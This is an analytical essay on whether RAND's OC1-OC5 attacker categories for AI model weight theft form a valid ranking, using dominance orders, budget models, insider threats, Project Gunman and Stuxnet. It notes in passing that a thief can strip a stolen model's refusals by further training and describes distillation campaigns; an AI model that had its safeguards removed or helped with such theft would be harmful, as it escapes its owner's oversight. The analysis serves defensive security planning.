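# Do State Resources Justify Ranking Attackers in Tiers?

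## RAND's five attacker categories

Security planners often sort attackers into tiers, with amateurs at the bottom and the most powerful states at the top. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit public policy research organisation RAND, ranks attackers who might steal from AI companies in five categories, each defined to include the capacities of all those below it. One argument for such a ranking is that a large state programme can use its resources to acquire whatever it lacks, such as an insider, a skill or the patience for a long operation, so it can obtain anything a weaker attacker has. Critics answer that states are bureaucracies that avoid some risks and need their best people for other work, and that a smaller attacker may be stronger than they are on a particular point. The dispute affects whether a company that has prepared for the top category can assume that it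 has prepared for all the others.

### What a thief would gain

A model such as GPT-4 produces its answers by doing arithmetic on the user's input with an enormous set of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are good, so the finished weights hold the model's capabilities. Anyone with a copy of them, the model's architecture (the plan by which the numbers fit together) and enough computing power can run the model. RAND concentrated on the weights because training them is so expensive. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while it estimates that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights.

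Theft also ends the owner's control. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, pointed out in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*) that a company's monitoring covers only people who use the model through the company's own service. The model's built-in refusals offer little protection either, since a thief can remove them with some further training.

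States have several possible reasons to steal AI models. Nevo mentioned economic and strategic competition, in which stolen models might put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise be. He worried most about somebody using a dangerous model to do something terrible, a danger that remains when a newer model comes out. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post, Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if it speeds up AI research, because a lagging country could use it in its own laboratories. Banerjee also gives reasons for a state to hold back. The resale value is doubtful if freely downloadable models trail the best ones by only a couple of months. Exposure would harm diplomatic relations, and companies might tighten their security so much after a first theft that the state could not steal from them again.

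In September 2026 three US agencies, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation, which means training one's own model on the outputs of a better one. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the companies drew billions of tokens through millions of requests, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. In CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy rejected the charge as an attack on China's AI industry. Distillation copies what a model does without taking its weights, so the advisory is evidence only of motive. It also slightly weakens the case that these firms would steal weights, since a firm that gets much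 of what it wants through a pool of accounts has less need to break in. However, a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, quoted in the same CNN story, named model weights among the high-value targets for espionage and extortion.

### The categories and their numbers

RAND calls its attacker classes operational capacity categories, OC1 to OC5. Each definition describes a reference team, and an operation belongs in the category if it is "roughly less capable than or comparable to" that team. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI companies can protect their research know-how, reprints the definitions. A short summary of each follows.

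| Category | Reference team | Time | Budget, up to | Infrastructure | Prior access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | None | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal | None |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major | None for the group, significant for the insider |
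| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from a variety of professions | A year | $10 million | Vast, plus state resources | Not specified |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level, built up over decades, plus state resources | Not specified for the particular target |

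OC1 covers hobbyists and experienced hackers who try the same attack on large numbers of targets to see where it works. OC3, a team of ten professionals, represents well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies. From OC4 upwards, the team includes people who recruit human sources and people who carry out physical operations, and it can use powers that only a state has. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris two examples of these powers: legal cover, which lets the team commit crimes with impunity, and the interception of communications across a whole society.

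At least one historical case supports the phrase about expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method for breaking encryption, became public in the late 1980s. People at IBM later disclosed that they had known of it since about the mid-1970s, and that the NSA already knew of it when they raised it with the agency. Nevo cited this case to argue that an intelligence agency may know whole classes of attack that defenders have never heard of.

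Dividing each category's budget by its number of people gives $1,000 per person in OC1, $10,000 in OC2, $100,000 in both OC3 and OC4, and $1 million in OC5. The standard state operation (OC4) therefore has no more money per person than the criminal group (OC3), and has to spread it over a longer period. Its advantages over the criminal group are its size, mix of professions, infrastructure and legal powers. The budgets also leave out most of what a state has already paid for. RAND observes that an agency that keeps a stock of attack tools can mount one more attack for much less than the tools cost to develop.

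### A security level for each category

RAND matched the five categories with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, and defined each level by the attacker it should stop. A system at SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts. At SL2 it can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts, at SL3 cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and at SL4 most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as the level at which a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions.

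RAND paired each level's definition with a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimated to be the minimum for reaching that level. It drew up the lists with the help of experts, who also scored how feasible 38 kinds of attack are for each category of attacker. The benchmarks are cumulative, so an organisation at SL4 also meets those for SL1 to SL3. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, reasoning that an attacker with a large stock of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know of or has not yet fixed) can get through several layers in turn. The threat model includes insiders, people who misuse their authorised access to the organisation, only from SL3 upwards. RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system secured only to SL2.

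In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve for the time being, but several later proposals aim for it. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run trained models while protecting them from the most advanced states. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same five attacker categories to define a second set of levels for research know-how, so a company might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. Any fault in the ordering of attackers would affect all of this work.

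### What RAND stipulates

RAND's claims for its ranking are modest. It notes that attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce size, infrastructure and existing access to the organisation, and it simplifies these factors into "a single scale". It calls the categories monotonic, meaning that each includes the capacities of all preceding ones "by definition". RAND offers the ranking because companies and policymakers want to match more capable models with stricter security, which requires distinct levels. In setting out the categories, it does not argue that the order holds because states are rich.

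RAND cautions that the categories mark thresholds along a continuum, so an operation with 90 people and one with 110 may fall into different categories without differing in kind. The category titles only give examples, and the definition takes precedence where the two disagree. A government bureau that puts ten hackers and $1 million on a target for a few months is therefore running an OC3 operation, even though the examples in OC3's title are crime syndicates and insiders. RAND acknowledges that the simplification has limits and advises readers to find the category that best fits the operation they fear, then adjust their defences where the fit is poor.

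The categories depend on a single scale even without the sentence about monotonicity, because deciding whether an operation is "less capable than" a reference team requires judging which of the two is more capable overall. That is easy when one side has more people, money and time, but harder when one side has more money and the other already has a password to the target system.

Although their titles name actors, the categories also apply to operations. An operation is one attempt on one target, with its own staff, budget and time. The same hacker group can fall in OC3 when it concentrates on a single victim and in OC2 when it runs a low-priority attack on many. A state's operations can also fall in different categories. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that most countries can reach OC4 at best, while a few extremely capable ones can mount a hundred such operations every year. He compared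 OC4 operations to a country's army and OC5 operations to its special forces. The published figures roughly fit this account. RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. It puts North Korea's alleged investment in cyber operations at around $400 million to $800 million, which is less than the budget ceiling for a single OC5 operation, though that ceiling covers several years of work.

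The scale therefore ranks the individual operations of a state such as Russia, rather than the state itself. Anyone who argues from state resources starts with the wealth of the whole state, and still has to show how much of it reaches the team assigned to a particular AI company.

### The two kinds of attacker in OC3

OC3 fits the single scale worst because it covers two kinds of attacker, neither of which is at least as strong as the other on every point. Nevo described the category as containing two threat models. One is a group of ten experienced professionals with a million dollars and major attack infrastructure but no access to the target. The other is an insider, such as a senior member of the company's research team. The insider has far less money and expertise than the group and may know little about hacking, but starts with access to sensitive material that the group would have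 to work to obtain.

RAND acknowledges that OC3 is more diverse than the other categories. It groups insiders with the category's other attackers because robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, but similar defence costs don't show which attacker is more capable. The definition seems to reflect this difficulty, since RAND adds insiders to OC3 by name rather than by comparing them with the reference team.

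The same problem affects the higher categories. If OC4 includes every capacity of OC3, it includes that of a senior researcher who can already reach the weights. But there is no insider in the definition of OC4. It describes an attacker with staff experienced in human intelligence, which includes recruiting insiders, and a year to recruit them. OC5 adds "access developed over decades", but its definition doesn't specify access to the AI company in question.

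### What is in dispute

The ordering is true by definition, because RAND stipulates that each higher category has every capacity of the categories below it. But each definition also describes a team, and a real team could fit that description without having all of those capacities. The dispute is over whether real operations that fit a higher category's description can also do whatever the operations below them can do.

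States' resources are one reason to rank attackers in tiers, though people often assume the ranking without spelling out the argument. Banerjee considers in a footnote whether AI tools might one day let much weaker attackers steal weights. He thinks this very unlikely, and adds that such attackers would be no concern anyway because states would be "worse and scarier". Nevo treats adversaries with fewer resources as a threat in their own right, alongside nation-states' hackers, and says AI will increasingly strengthen them. Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris about states' special powers, including legal cover, interception and a large supply of zero-days. These make a state stronger in specific ways, but they don't show that it is superior in general, since none of them is the same as a trusted employee's access.

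Suppose a state assigns a hundred people and $10 million to a year-long operation against one AI company, where it has no insider. A senior researcher at the company has a grievance, no budget, and permission to read the weights. By stipulation, the state's operation has the researcher's capacity, but in practice this is true only if its hundred people can recruit such a person, plant one, or find another way to the same files within the year.

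## When several attacker attributes can be ranked on one scale

The hundred-person state team and the aggrieved researcher are hard to rank because each has some advantage over the other. Analysts who want to record such differences write an attacker profile, a list of separate attributes such as money, skill, access, time and willingness to take risks. They can put some sets of profiles in a single ranking as they stand, but for others they must first decide which attributes matter most.

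### Total orders, partial orders and dominance

People's heights form a total order. Of any two people, one is at least as tall as the other, so everyone can stand in a single line from shortest to tallest. In a partial order, only some pairs can be ranked.

Attacker profiles usually form a partial order. One attacker dominates another if it is at least as strong on every attribute and stronger on at least one. Suppose a hacker group has a skill of 8 and access of 1, and an insider has a skill of 2 and access of 6 (the numbers are invented, and higher is better). Neither dominates the other. A third attacker with a skill of 9 and access of 7 would dominate both, so it would belong above them even though neither of them ranks above the other. Likewise, OC4 belongs above OC3 if it dominates both the crime syndicates and the insiders in OC3, so the mixture of the two doesn't by itself undermine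 that ranking.

Dominance lets defenders draw conclusions about weaker attackers. In *Security Engineering of OpenClaw*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied a system whose AI agents can run commands on a computer. They rated attackers from 0 to 1 on four attributes: how much of the network the attacker can reach, how much it can shape the messages the agents read, its influence over the system's add-ons, and its privileges on the local machine. They reasoned that if a weaker attacker can exploit a flaw, so can any attacker at least as strong on all four. It follows that a defence that stops the stronger attacker also stops the weaker one. A company that prepares for OC5 and expects to be safe from OC1 to OC4 relies on this inference.

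Dominance becomes rarer as the list of attributes grows. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project on the misuse of freely downloadable AI models, profiles attackers on six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Five of these have five tiers and infrastructure has four, which allows 12,500 profiles. A sequence in which every profile dominates the one before it can contain at most 24 profiles, because each step must raise at least one attribute by at least one tier, and the lowest and highest profiles are only 23 such increases apart. If two profiles were drawn at random, one would dominate the other only about one time in ten.

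Real attackers are easier to rank than attackers with randomly drawn attributes, because those with more money also tend to have more staff and infrastructure. A large state programme would probably be near the top on all three. But some attackers have mixed profiles, such as Zhang's example of a small cell of homegrown extremists that has little money or infrastructure but knows its field well and can spend a long time on the task.

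### Three ways to get a single ranking

If each attacker scores at least as high as the next on every attribute, and higher on at least one, their order follows from their profiles without further judgement.

Where they don't, an analyst can compute a weighted sum by multiplying each attribute by a weight that reflects its importance and adding up the results. Jamshidi and colleagues also did this, because they needed a single number for the attacker's strength to plot how risk grows with it. They fixed the four weights before the experiments to reflect the priorities of a typical business. A weighted sum ranks any two attackers, but it lets strength on one attribute make up for weakness on another. With equal weights, the hacker group above scores 9 and the insider 8. If access counts double, the insider ranks higher, with 14 to the group's 10.

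The attributes are also often only ordinal, meaning that their ratings show which of two attackers is higher but not by how much. If 6 and 8 are just labels for "high access", an analyst could as well have given the insider an 8, and the insider would then have won 10 to 9 with equal weights. The sum of ordinal ratings therefore depends partly on how somebody numbered the tiers.

A defender also can't assume that measures that stop the higher-scoring attacker will stop the lower-scoring one. Suppose an attack works only for someone with an access score of at least 5. The insider can carry it out and the group can't, even though the group has the higher total when the attributes are weighted equally.

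The last method is stipulation, in which the scale's designer sets the order, as RAND did. A designer with good judgement will try to make the order match real dominance, but a defender who draws conclusions about the lower categories from the top one has to check separately that it does.

### How published scales treat the problem

Under the evaluation methodology of Common Criteria (2022), an international standard for testing the security of IT products, evaluators estimate the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment an attacker would need to exploit each flaw, and assign points to each of these factors. The points determine whether exploiting the flaw requires Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High "attack potential". At one of the lower levels of testing, a product fails if an attacker with less than Enhanced-Basic potential could exploit any flaw in it.

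Compressing five values into a few levels lets very different attacks share a level. An attack that takes weeks of work with ordinary tools might rate the same as one that takes a rare expert an afternoon. But Common Criteria rates an attack on a particular product, which helps with insiders. An employee already knows the product and has the opportunity to attack it, so the evaluator can account for that when working out what else the attack would need.

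OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2021), a common language for exchanging information about cyber threats, rates attackers' skill and resources on separate scales. *6.2 Attack Resource Level*, a part of the STIX documentation that draws on a 2007 Intel publication, has six levels: individual, club, contest, team, organisation and government. The skill scale has seven, from "none" to "strategic". According to *6.11 Threat Actor Sophistication*, the scales are separate because a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill might have those of an organised crime ring. The separation isn't complete, though, because a "strategic" attacker is one who can influence supply chains to introduce flaws into products, and few people could do that without a large organisation behind them.

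Aerospace Corporation's *Notional Risk Scores*, a method for judging cyber risks to spacecraft and their ground systems, ranks attackers on a single stipulated list of seven tiers. In increasing order, they are script kiddies (novices who run other people's attack tools), hackers for hire, small hacker teams, insider threats, large well-organised teams, highly capable state actors and the most capable state actors. Six of these can be read as a progression in size or professionalism. Insiders don't fit it because they are defined by where they work. An insider at a satellite operator may be able to send commands that a large outside team would need months to gain access to, yet be unable to write any attack software.

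Aerospace Corporation describes the method's scores as a starting point that relies on subjective expert judgement. Ear (2025) examined the method in a doctoral dissertation, *Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks*, and came to much the same view. The tiers are only one of three inputs to the likelihood of an attack, along with the difficulty of the technique and the attacker's motivation, which the method assumes to be higher for more critical systems.

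A scale for attacks on phone logins puts insiders much higher. In *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication*, Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg (2020) rated attackers on two ordinal scales. Capability rises from an ordinary user through a developer to an insider who may hold the cryptographic keys. Effort, which covers time, computing power and other resources, rises from an individual through an organisation to a nation state. They combined the two scales into four classes, the highest for attackers who are certain to succeed. An individual with the keys can be in this class, while a nation state that knows only what an ordinary user knows falls in the class below.

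Mayrhofer and colleagues also assumed, without testing it, that a nation state can compel organisations or individuals to help it. If that were always true, a state could use its resources to gain an insider's access whenever it needed to, and ranking attackers by resources would be much easier to defend.

| Scale | What it ranks | Where insiders appear |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's categories | Operations against AI companies | Third of five, alongside crime syndicates |
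| Aerospace Corporation | Attackers of space systems | Fourth of seven, above small hacker teams and below large ones |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | Attackers of phone logins | At the top for capability, whatever their resources |
| Zhang | People who might misuse AI models | In the second of four infrastructure tiers, with five other attributes rated separately |

The rankings place insiders differently partly because they concern different targets. Someone with the owner's keys can open a phone at once, whereas an employee at a satellite operator may have permission to do very little. But the range of positions suggests that insiders have no natural place in a ranking of attackers, and that each designer had to choose one.

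### When a larger budget is enough

The argument from state resources offers a way around this difficulty. An attacker who can buy access doesn't need to start with it, so the richer of two attackers might dominate the poorer one by buying the access it lacks. A small illustrative model, which RAND does not use, shows when this works.

Suppose two attackers buy all their attributes with money, and each attribute has a constant price per unit. The two may face different prices. For example, an employee might help a friend for a small sum but demand far more from a foreign intelligence service.

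Suppose the poorer attacker has a budget of 10 and the richer one has 100. A unit of skill costs each of them 1. A unit of access costs the poorer attacker 1 and the richer one 20. If both spend everything on access, the poorer attacker gets 10 units and the richer one gets 5, so the richer attacker can't match the poorer one's access even with ten times the money.

The outcome depends on how the poorer attacker divides its budget:

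| The poorer attacker buys | Cost to the poorer attacker | Cost of the same to the richer attacker | Can the richer attacker afford it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 skill | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| 6 skill, 4 access | 10 | 86 | Yes |
| 5 skill, 5 access | 10 | 105 | No |
| 10 access | 10 | 200 | No |

A general rule follows from the last row. The richer attacker can reach everything that the poorer one can if, and only if, its budget advantage is at least as large as its worst price disadvantage. If the poorer attacker has a budget of *b* and pays *p* per unit of some attribute, it can buy at most *b*/*p* units. A richer attacker that pays *P* per unit would need *P* × *b*/*p* to match this, so it can do so only if its budget *B* is large enough that *B*/*b* is at least *P*/*p*. The hardest purchase to match puts all the money into the attribute with the largest *P*/*p*, because any mixture with other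 attributes is cheaper to copy. In the example, the budget advantage is 10 and the worst price disadvantage is 20. A budget of 200 would have been enough.

If the aim is for the richer attacker to match the poorer one on every attribute, only the richer attacker's worst price matters. Even if it could get skill for a hundredth of what the poorer one pays, perhaps because it has trained hackers for decades, it still couldn't buy 10 units of access.

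The rule also covers only what the richer attacker can reach with one purchase at a time, since money spent on skill can't also be spent on access. To be safely ahead of every possible version of the poorer attacker, the richer one would need 10 units each of skill and access at once, which would cost it 210. In general, its budget advantage would have to be at least the sum of its price disadvantages across all attributes, not just the largest. This stricter condition fits a team that has to equip itself before it knows which weaker attacker it will be compared with. The looser one fits an attacker who studies the target and then buys what the job needs, which seems closer to how a well-planned operation would work.

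### RAND's budget ceilings in the model

The budget ceiling for OC4 is 10 times that for OC3, and the ceiling for OC5 is 1,000 times that for OC3. If each team spends up to its ceiling, an OC4 team can buy whatever an OC3 team can, as long as no attribute costs it more than 10 times as much. For an OC5 team, the limit is 1,000 times as much. If states had to pay 50 times the going rate for an insider, the money argument would fail for OC4 but still hold for OC5.

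The stricter condition reduces OC4's margin further. Suppose a state pays the same as a criminal group for expertise, staff and infrastructure, and eight times as much for access. It passes the looser test because its worst disadvantage is 8, but narrowly fails the stricter one because its disadvantages add up to 11 (1 + 1 + 1 + 8).

These ratios are rough because they compare ceilings. A real OC4 operation might have only two or three times the money of a well-funded OC3 one, so a much smaller price disadvantage would make it fail the test. But counting the tools a state has already paid for would lower its effective prices for skill and infrastructure, and would lower its price for access only if the state had also recruited people in advance.

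The model can also underestimate the richer attacker because it treats every extra unit of access as valuable, when a thief may need only one employee who can read the weights. If four units of access were enough for any attack on the company, the poorer attacker's ability to buy ten wouldn't matter, because the richer attacker can match any mixture with up to four units, as the second row of the table shows. A state might also find a technical route to the same files, without an insider. An attacker that fails to dominate on attributes may therefore still be able to do everything a defender fears.

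### What money cannot fix

The argument covers only convertible attributes, those an attacker can acquire with money in the time available. Several attributes that matter for stealing model weights may not be convertible.

Access that an attacker already holds is the clearest example. The aggrieved researcher didn't buy permission to read the weights and may have no budget at all. Relative to a budget of zero, the state's budget is infinitely large, but the state still can't match the researcher unless it can pay for equivalent access. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget of 100 can't match an insider who has no money but starts with 10 units of access, because buying that access would cost 200. The richer attacker needs enough money to buy everything the poorer one starts with and also to match whatever the poorer one could go on to buy.

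Zhang rates infrastructure (what an attacker controls now) separately from money (what it could acquire). An insider's position counts as infrastructure, so a penniless insider and a rich outsider get different profiles. A scale based only on budget would put the insider at the bottom.

An attacker may also be able to buy an attribute, but not in time to use it. Lead time is the time between deciding to acquire a capability and being able to use it. If an operation has a year and placing a recruit in the right job takes eighteen months, a larger budget won't provide that access in time. An attacker that began earlier may already have a recruit in place, whatever its budget. RAND's higher categories get more time as well as more money, so lead time is less of a problem for OC5, which has years to prepare, than for OC4.

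Prices may also rise as an attacker recruits more insiders. A company might have only a handful of employees who can copy the weights, and each refusal increases the attacker's risk of exposure. The second insider may cost much more than the first, and a third may be unavailable at any price. Doubling the budget would then buy much less than twice the access.

Money can't directly buy some attributes. An agency can't buy the willingness to take risks of someone who is ready to go to prison for a cause, though it may be able to recruit such a person. Other attributes get worse as an attacker grows. A researcher who acts alone has no accomplices who might talk, while anyone in an operation with a hundred staff could make a mistake or defect. The researcher is better placed to keep this kind of secret, and hiring more staff would widen the gap.

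## The argument that large states can obtain whatever they lack

Defenders of the ranking can grant that some attributes can't be bought, because their argument doesn't depend on spending alone. A large state also has everything it paid for in earlier years, powers that come with being a state, and the chance to try again after a failure.

1. Money buys skilled people and the tools they use.
2. A standing programme makes each further attack cheap, because it has already paid for most of what the attack needs.
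3. States hold powers that nobody else can buy, such as legal cover and the interception of a whole society's communications.
4. A state can make many attempts, so it can afford to fail in most of them.
5. Therefore a top state operation can do whatever a weaker attacker can.

The conclusion has a weaker and a stronger reading. The weaker is that a state can eventually acquire any capability, given enough time and money. The stronger is that it can acquire the capability at will, for its chosen target and before the operation's time runs out. Lead time matters only to the stronger reading, which fails if a recruit gets into the right job after the operation has ended. RAND's ranking depends on something close to the stronger reading, because its categories describe operations with limited time.

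### The Defense Science Board's six tiers

Much of this reasoning already appears in *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense. The report ranks potential attackers by skill and breadth of resources.

| Tier | Attackers | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Novices | Run attack code that other people wrote |
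| II | More experienced attackers | Write their own tools to exploit publicly known flaws |
| III | Skilled thieves of personal and corporate data | Find and use means of attack that defenders don't know about |
| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams | Discover new flaws and build attacks on them, in large organised teams |
| V | States | Create flaws by tampering with products during design, manufacture or delivery |
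| VI | States using all their military and intelligence capabilities | Add spies, bribery, blackmail and physical access, and run many such operations at once |

The tiers form three pairs. Attackers in Tiers I and II exploit known flaws, those in Tiers III and IV can discover new ones, and those in Tiers V and VI can create flaws in systems that are otherwise well protected. The Board linked each pair to a level of spending. It wrote that the top pair requires billions of dollars and years of work, which it thought only a few countries could manage, including the United States, China and Russia. It described the middle pair as better funded than the bottom one. Entering the bottom pair costs very little, and the Board cited prices of $40 to $4,000 for ready-made attack kits.

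The Board's scale has no separate tier for insiders. It treats them as a resource that a Tier VI state obtains through bribery or blackmail. The scale avoids the awkward mixture in RAND's OC3 by leaving out the employee who acts alone.

The Board came close to saying that large states can obtain whatever they lack. It allowed that one might argue that "most any target" would fall to Tier VI methods given enough time, but added that such an operation is expensive and ties up a great deal of resources. In its view, Tier VI attackers stand apart because they have the money, people and equipment to conduct many of these operations at once.

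Two of the Board's other remarks complicate the order of the tiers. First, states may use criminal groups or other outsiders as proxies, which gives a middle-tier group access to higher-tier capabilities. Second, the Board expected the threat of retaliation to deter the few states at the top, which have much to lose, but thought terrorist organisations and lone attackers could not be deterred. The tiers therefore rank attackers by what they can do, not by how likely they are to attack.

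### What money buys, and what it has already bought

Few people dispute that money buys a good deal of skill. The Board expected adversaries with financial means to improve on the tools available to everyone and to build more capable ones. *Commodification of Cyber Capabilities: A Grand Cyber Arms Bazaar* (2019) lists both buying and building among the common ways to acquire such capabilities.

Weaker attackers can buy from the same market, though. If anybody can buy an attack kit for the price of a used car, the kit gives a state no advantage. A state's money gives it an advantage when a capability costs more than a criminal group can afford, or when nobody sells it and the attacker has to build it.

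RAND gathered several figures to show how much the leading states can build:

| Date | Programme | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | US spy agencies | 231 cyber operations, and plans to place millions of implants (hidden hardware or software that gives access later) |
| 2015 | North Korea | 10 to 20 per cent of the military budget, or about $400 million to $800 million |
| 2020 | US Department of Defense | At least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and a further $2.6 billion for training |
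| 2023 | China | More than 175,000 hackers |

These figures are old, and some are shaky. The North Korean figure comes from a BBC story about a defector's warnings. The Department of Defense figure comes from a news report on its budget request, so it may differ from actual spending. RAND inferred the Chinese figure from testimony by Christopher Wray, then FBI director, to the congressional committee that decides the FBI's funding, so he had a reason to stress the size of the threat.

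Nevo estimated that an extremely capable state can mount a hundred OC4 operations a year. At the category's limits of 100 people and $10 million each, that would take 10,000 people and $1 billion. The money is a little over a quarter of the American figure for cyber operations, and the people are less than 6 per cent of the Chinese workforce. Even if the American and Chinese figures were three times too high, they would still cover all hundred operations. A leading state can therefore assign ordinary staff and money to attacking an AI company more or less at will. But headcounts don't show how many of these people could do the rarest jobs, and the Board worried that the United States had too few top-tier specialists.

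Past spending strengthens the case further, because a state can reuse its attack tools. In RAND's example, a tool for running one's own code through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A programme that uses it against ten targets has spent $50,000 per target on the tool. If the flaw it exploits still hasn't been fixed, the programme can attack an eleventh target and pay only for carrying out the attack.

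However, each use is risky because a defender who notices the attack may get the flaw fixed for everyone. This is one reason high-tier attackers try simpler methods first, as the Defense Science Board observed. They save their best tools for targets that need them, so a state may have a tool that would work against a particular AI company and still choose not to use it.

A stock of tools also helps with only some kinds of access. The same browser flaw may exist at every AI company, but an employee recruited at one can't open the files of another, so the state has to develop each insider separately. Implants fall in between, since they offer access at short notice but only where somebody has already placed them. Reuse therefore supports the claim that states can attack common software at will, but gives little support to the claim that they can produce an insider whenever they want one.

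### Powers that come with being a state

Nevo holds that states have powers that other attackers lack. The Board's best example of such a power is Project Gunman, the American name for a Soviet operation against US diplomats. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen bugged IBM typewriters reached the American embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. Soviet technicians had replaced a metal bar inside each machine with one that looked the same from outside but transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post.

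The operation took money and unusual skill, and some of the circuit design was new to NSA engineers. The Soviets also had to reach the typewriters, which they did through their unrestricted access to goods at customs checkpoints. A criminal group with the same engineers couldn't have controlled customs. Even the United States learned of the bugs only through a tip from an allied intelligence service, and about 25 engineers then worked six days a week, using X-rays, to find the modification.

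Gunman supports the claim that states can do things no other attacker can, but it worked because the typewriters had to cross Soviet territory. An American AI company's servers don't pass through a foreign government's customs on the way to its offices, although their components may pass through factories abroad. RAND says that most of its analysis assumes a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret. A company whose own government is willing to use state power against it at home would have a much harder time protecting its weights. Legal cover also helps most where the state controls the police, so a foreign agent who approaches an engineer in San Francisco can still be arrested.

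A special power may also make up for something that a state lacks. A state that intercepts the password of an employee who can read the weights may no longer need the employee. Whether this works depends on the company's defences, since a password is of little use where copying the weights requires several people's approval. Special powers therefore support the "at will" reading for targets within a state's reach. For other targets, they give the state some extra ways to try to get the weights, which may not work.

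### What repeated attempts can achieve

RAND explains the reasoning behind the fourth premise in a note to its expert scores. The scores concern the success of a single operation, and the chance of at least one success is higher if many attempts are likely. For example, if each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, which rises to 88 per cent with twenty attempts.

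But attempts on the same company are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the company's defences can defeat every attempt the state can make, and that otherwise each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success. A single attempt still has a 10 per cent chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is now only 45 per cent, and no number of attempts can raise it above 50 per cent. A failed attempt may also alert the company, which would make the next one harder.

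Spreading attempts across several companies helps a state that would accept any leading model. It helps less if the state wants one particular model or if all the companies have similar defences.

The premise also concerns a series of operations, whereas RAND's scale ranks each operation separately. Running twenty operations may give a state a good chance of success without making any one of them more capable. An OC5 team could make several attempts within one operation, but it would have to divide its people and money among them. So although a state's persistence gives a company good reason to fear it, that persistence is a poor reason to think that each of the state's operations can do whatever an insider can.

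### Stuxnet

Stuxnet is the best-known case in which attackers seem to have combined everything a state can obtain according to the argument. The computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. When it became public in 2010, it was the first computer attack known to have caused physical damage across a border. Journalists and researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

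Natanz was cut off from the internet, so the attackers needed detailed knowledge of its equipment and a way to carry the worm inside. In 2019 Yahoo News, relying on unnamed intelligence sources, reported that the Dutch intelligence service had recruited an Iranian engineer at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad. In this account the request came in 2004, and the Dutch set up two front companies to win work at the plant. The first company failed to get in, but the engineer entered in 2007 posing as a mechanic for the second, gathered information about the plant's systems and helped get the worm onto them.

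In 2024, the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant instead identified the man as a Dutch engineer who lived in Dubai. It put the cost of developing Stuxnet at more than $1 billion. In both accounts, Dutch intelligence supplied the insider and he got into the plant in 2007, but they differ on who he was, which is a reason for caution about the other details.

The cost is disputed as well. If the figure of more than $1 billion is right, Stuxnet used up the whole budget that RAND allows for an OC5 operation. Published comparisons of the two sides' costs disagree on which side paid more, and one puts the defender's costs at seven times the attacker's. Slayton analyzed the operation's costs and benefits in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, an article in the winter 2016/17 issue of *International Security*. According to the Belfer Center's brief based on her article, Stuxnet probably cost the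 attackers more than the defenders and was relatively ineffective. Valeriano, who reviewed the article for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, also contrasted the "enormous" operation with the rather cheap security measures at an isolated plant, but he thought an attack's results may matter more than its cost.

For ranking attackers, Stuxnet's success in getting in matters more than its effect on Iran's nuclear programme. The attackers reached a heavily guarded system with no outside connection by using an insider they didn't have at the start. A hacker group without such an insider would probably have failed, and so would a mechanic without the worm. Stuxnet is therefore good evidence that states can eventually combine an insider, rare technical skill and years of patience.

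Stuxnet is much weaker evidence that large states can obtain what they lack at will. If the press accounts are right, two of the world's most capable intelligence communities had to ask a third country for help, one front company failed, and about three years passed between the request and the engineer's entry. That is too long for an OC4 operation, though not for an OC5 one. Iran's nuclear programme was also among the highest priorities of both governments, so Stuxnet only shows what they could do against a target of that importance.

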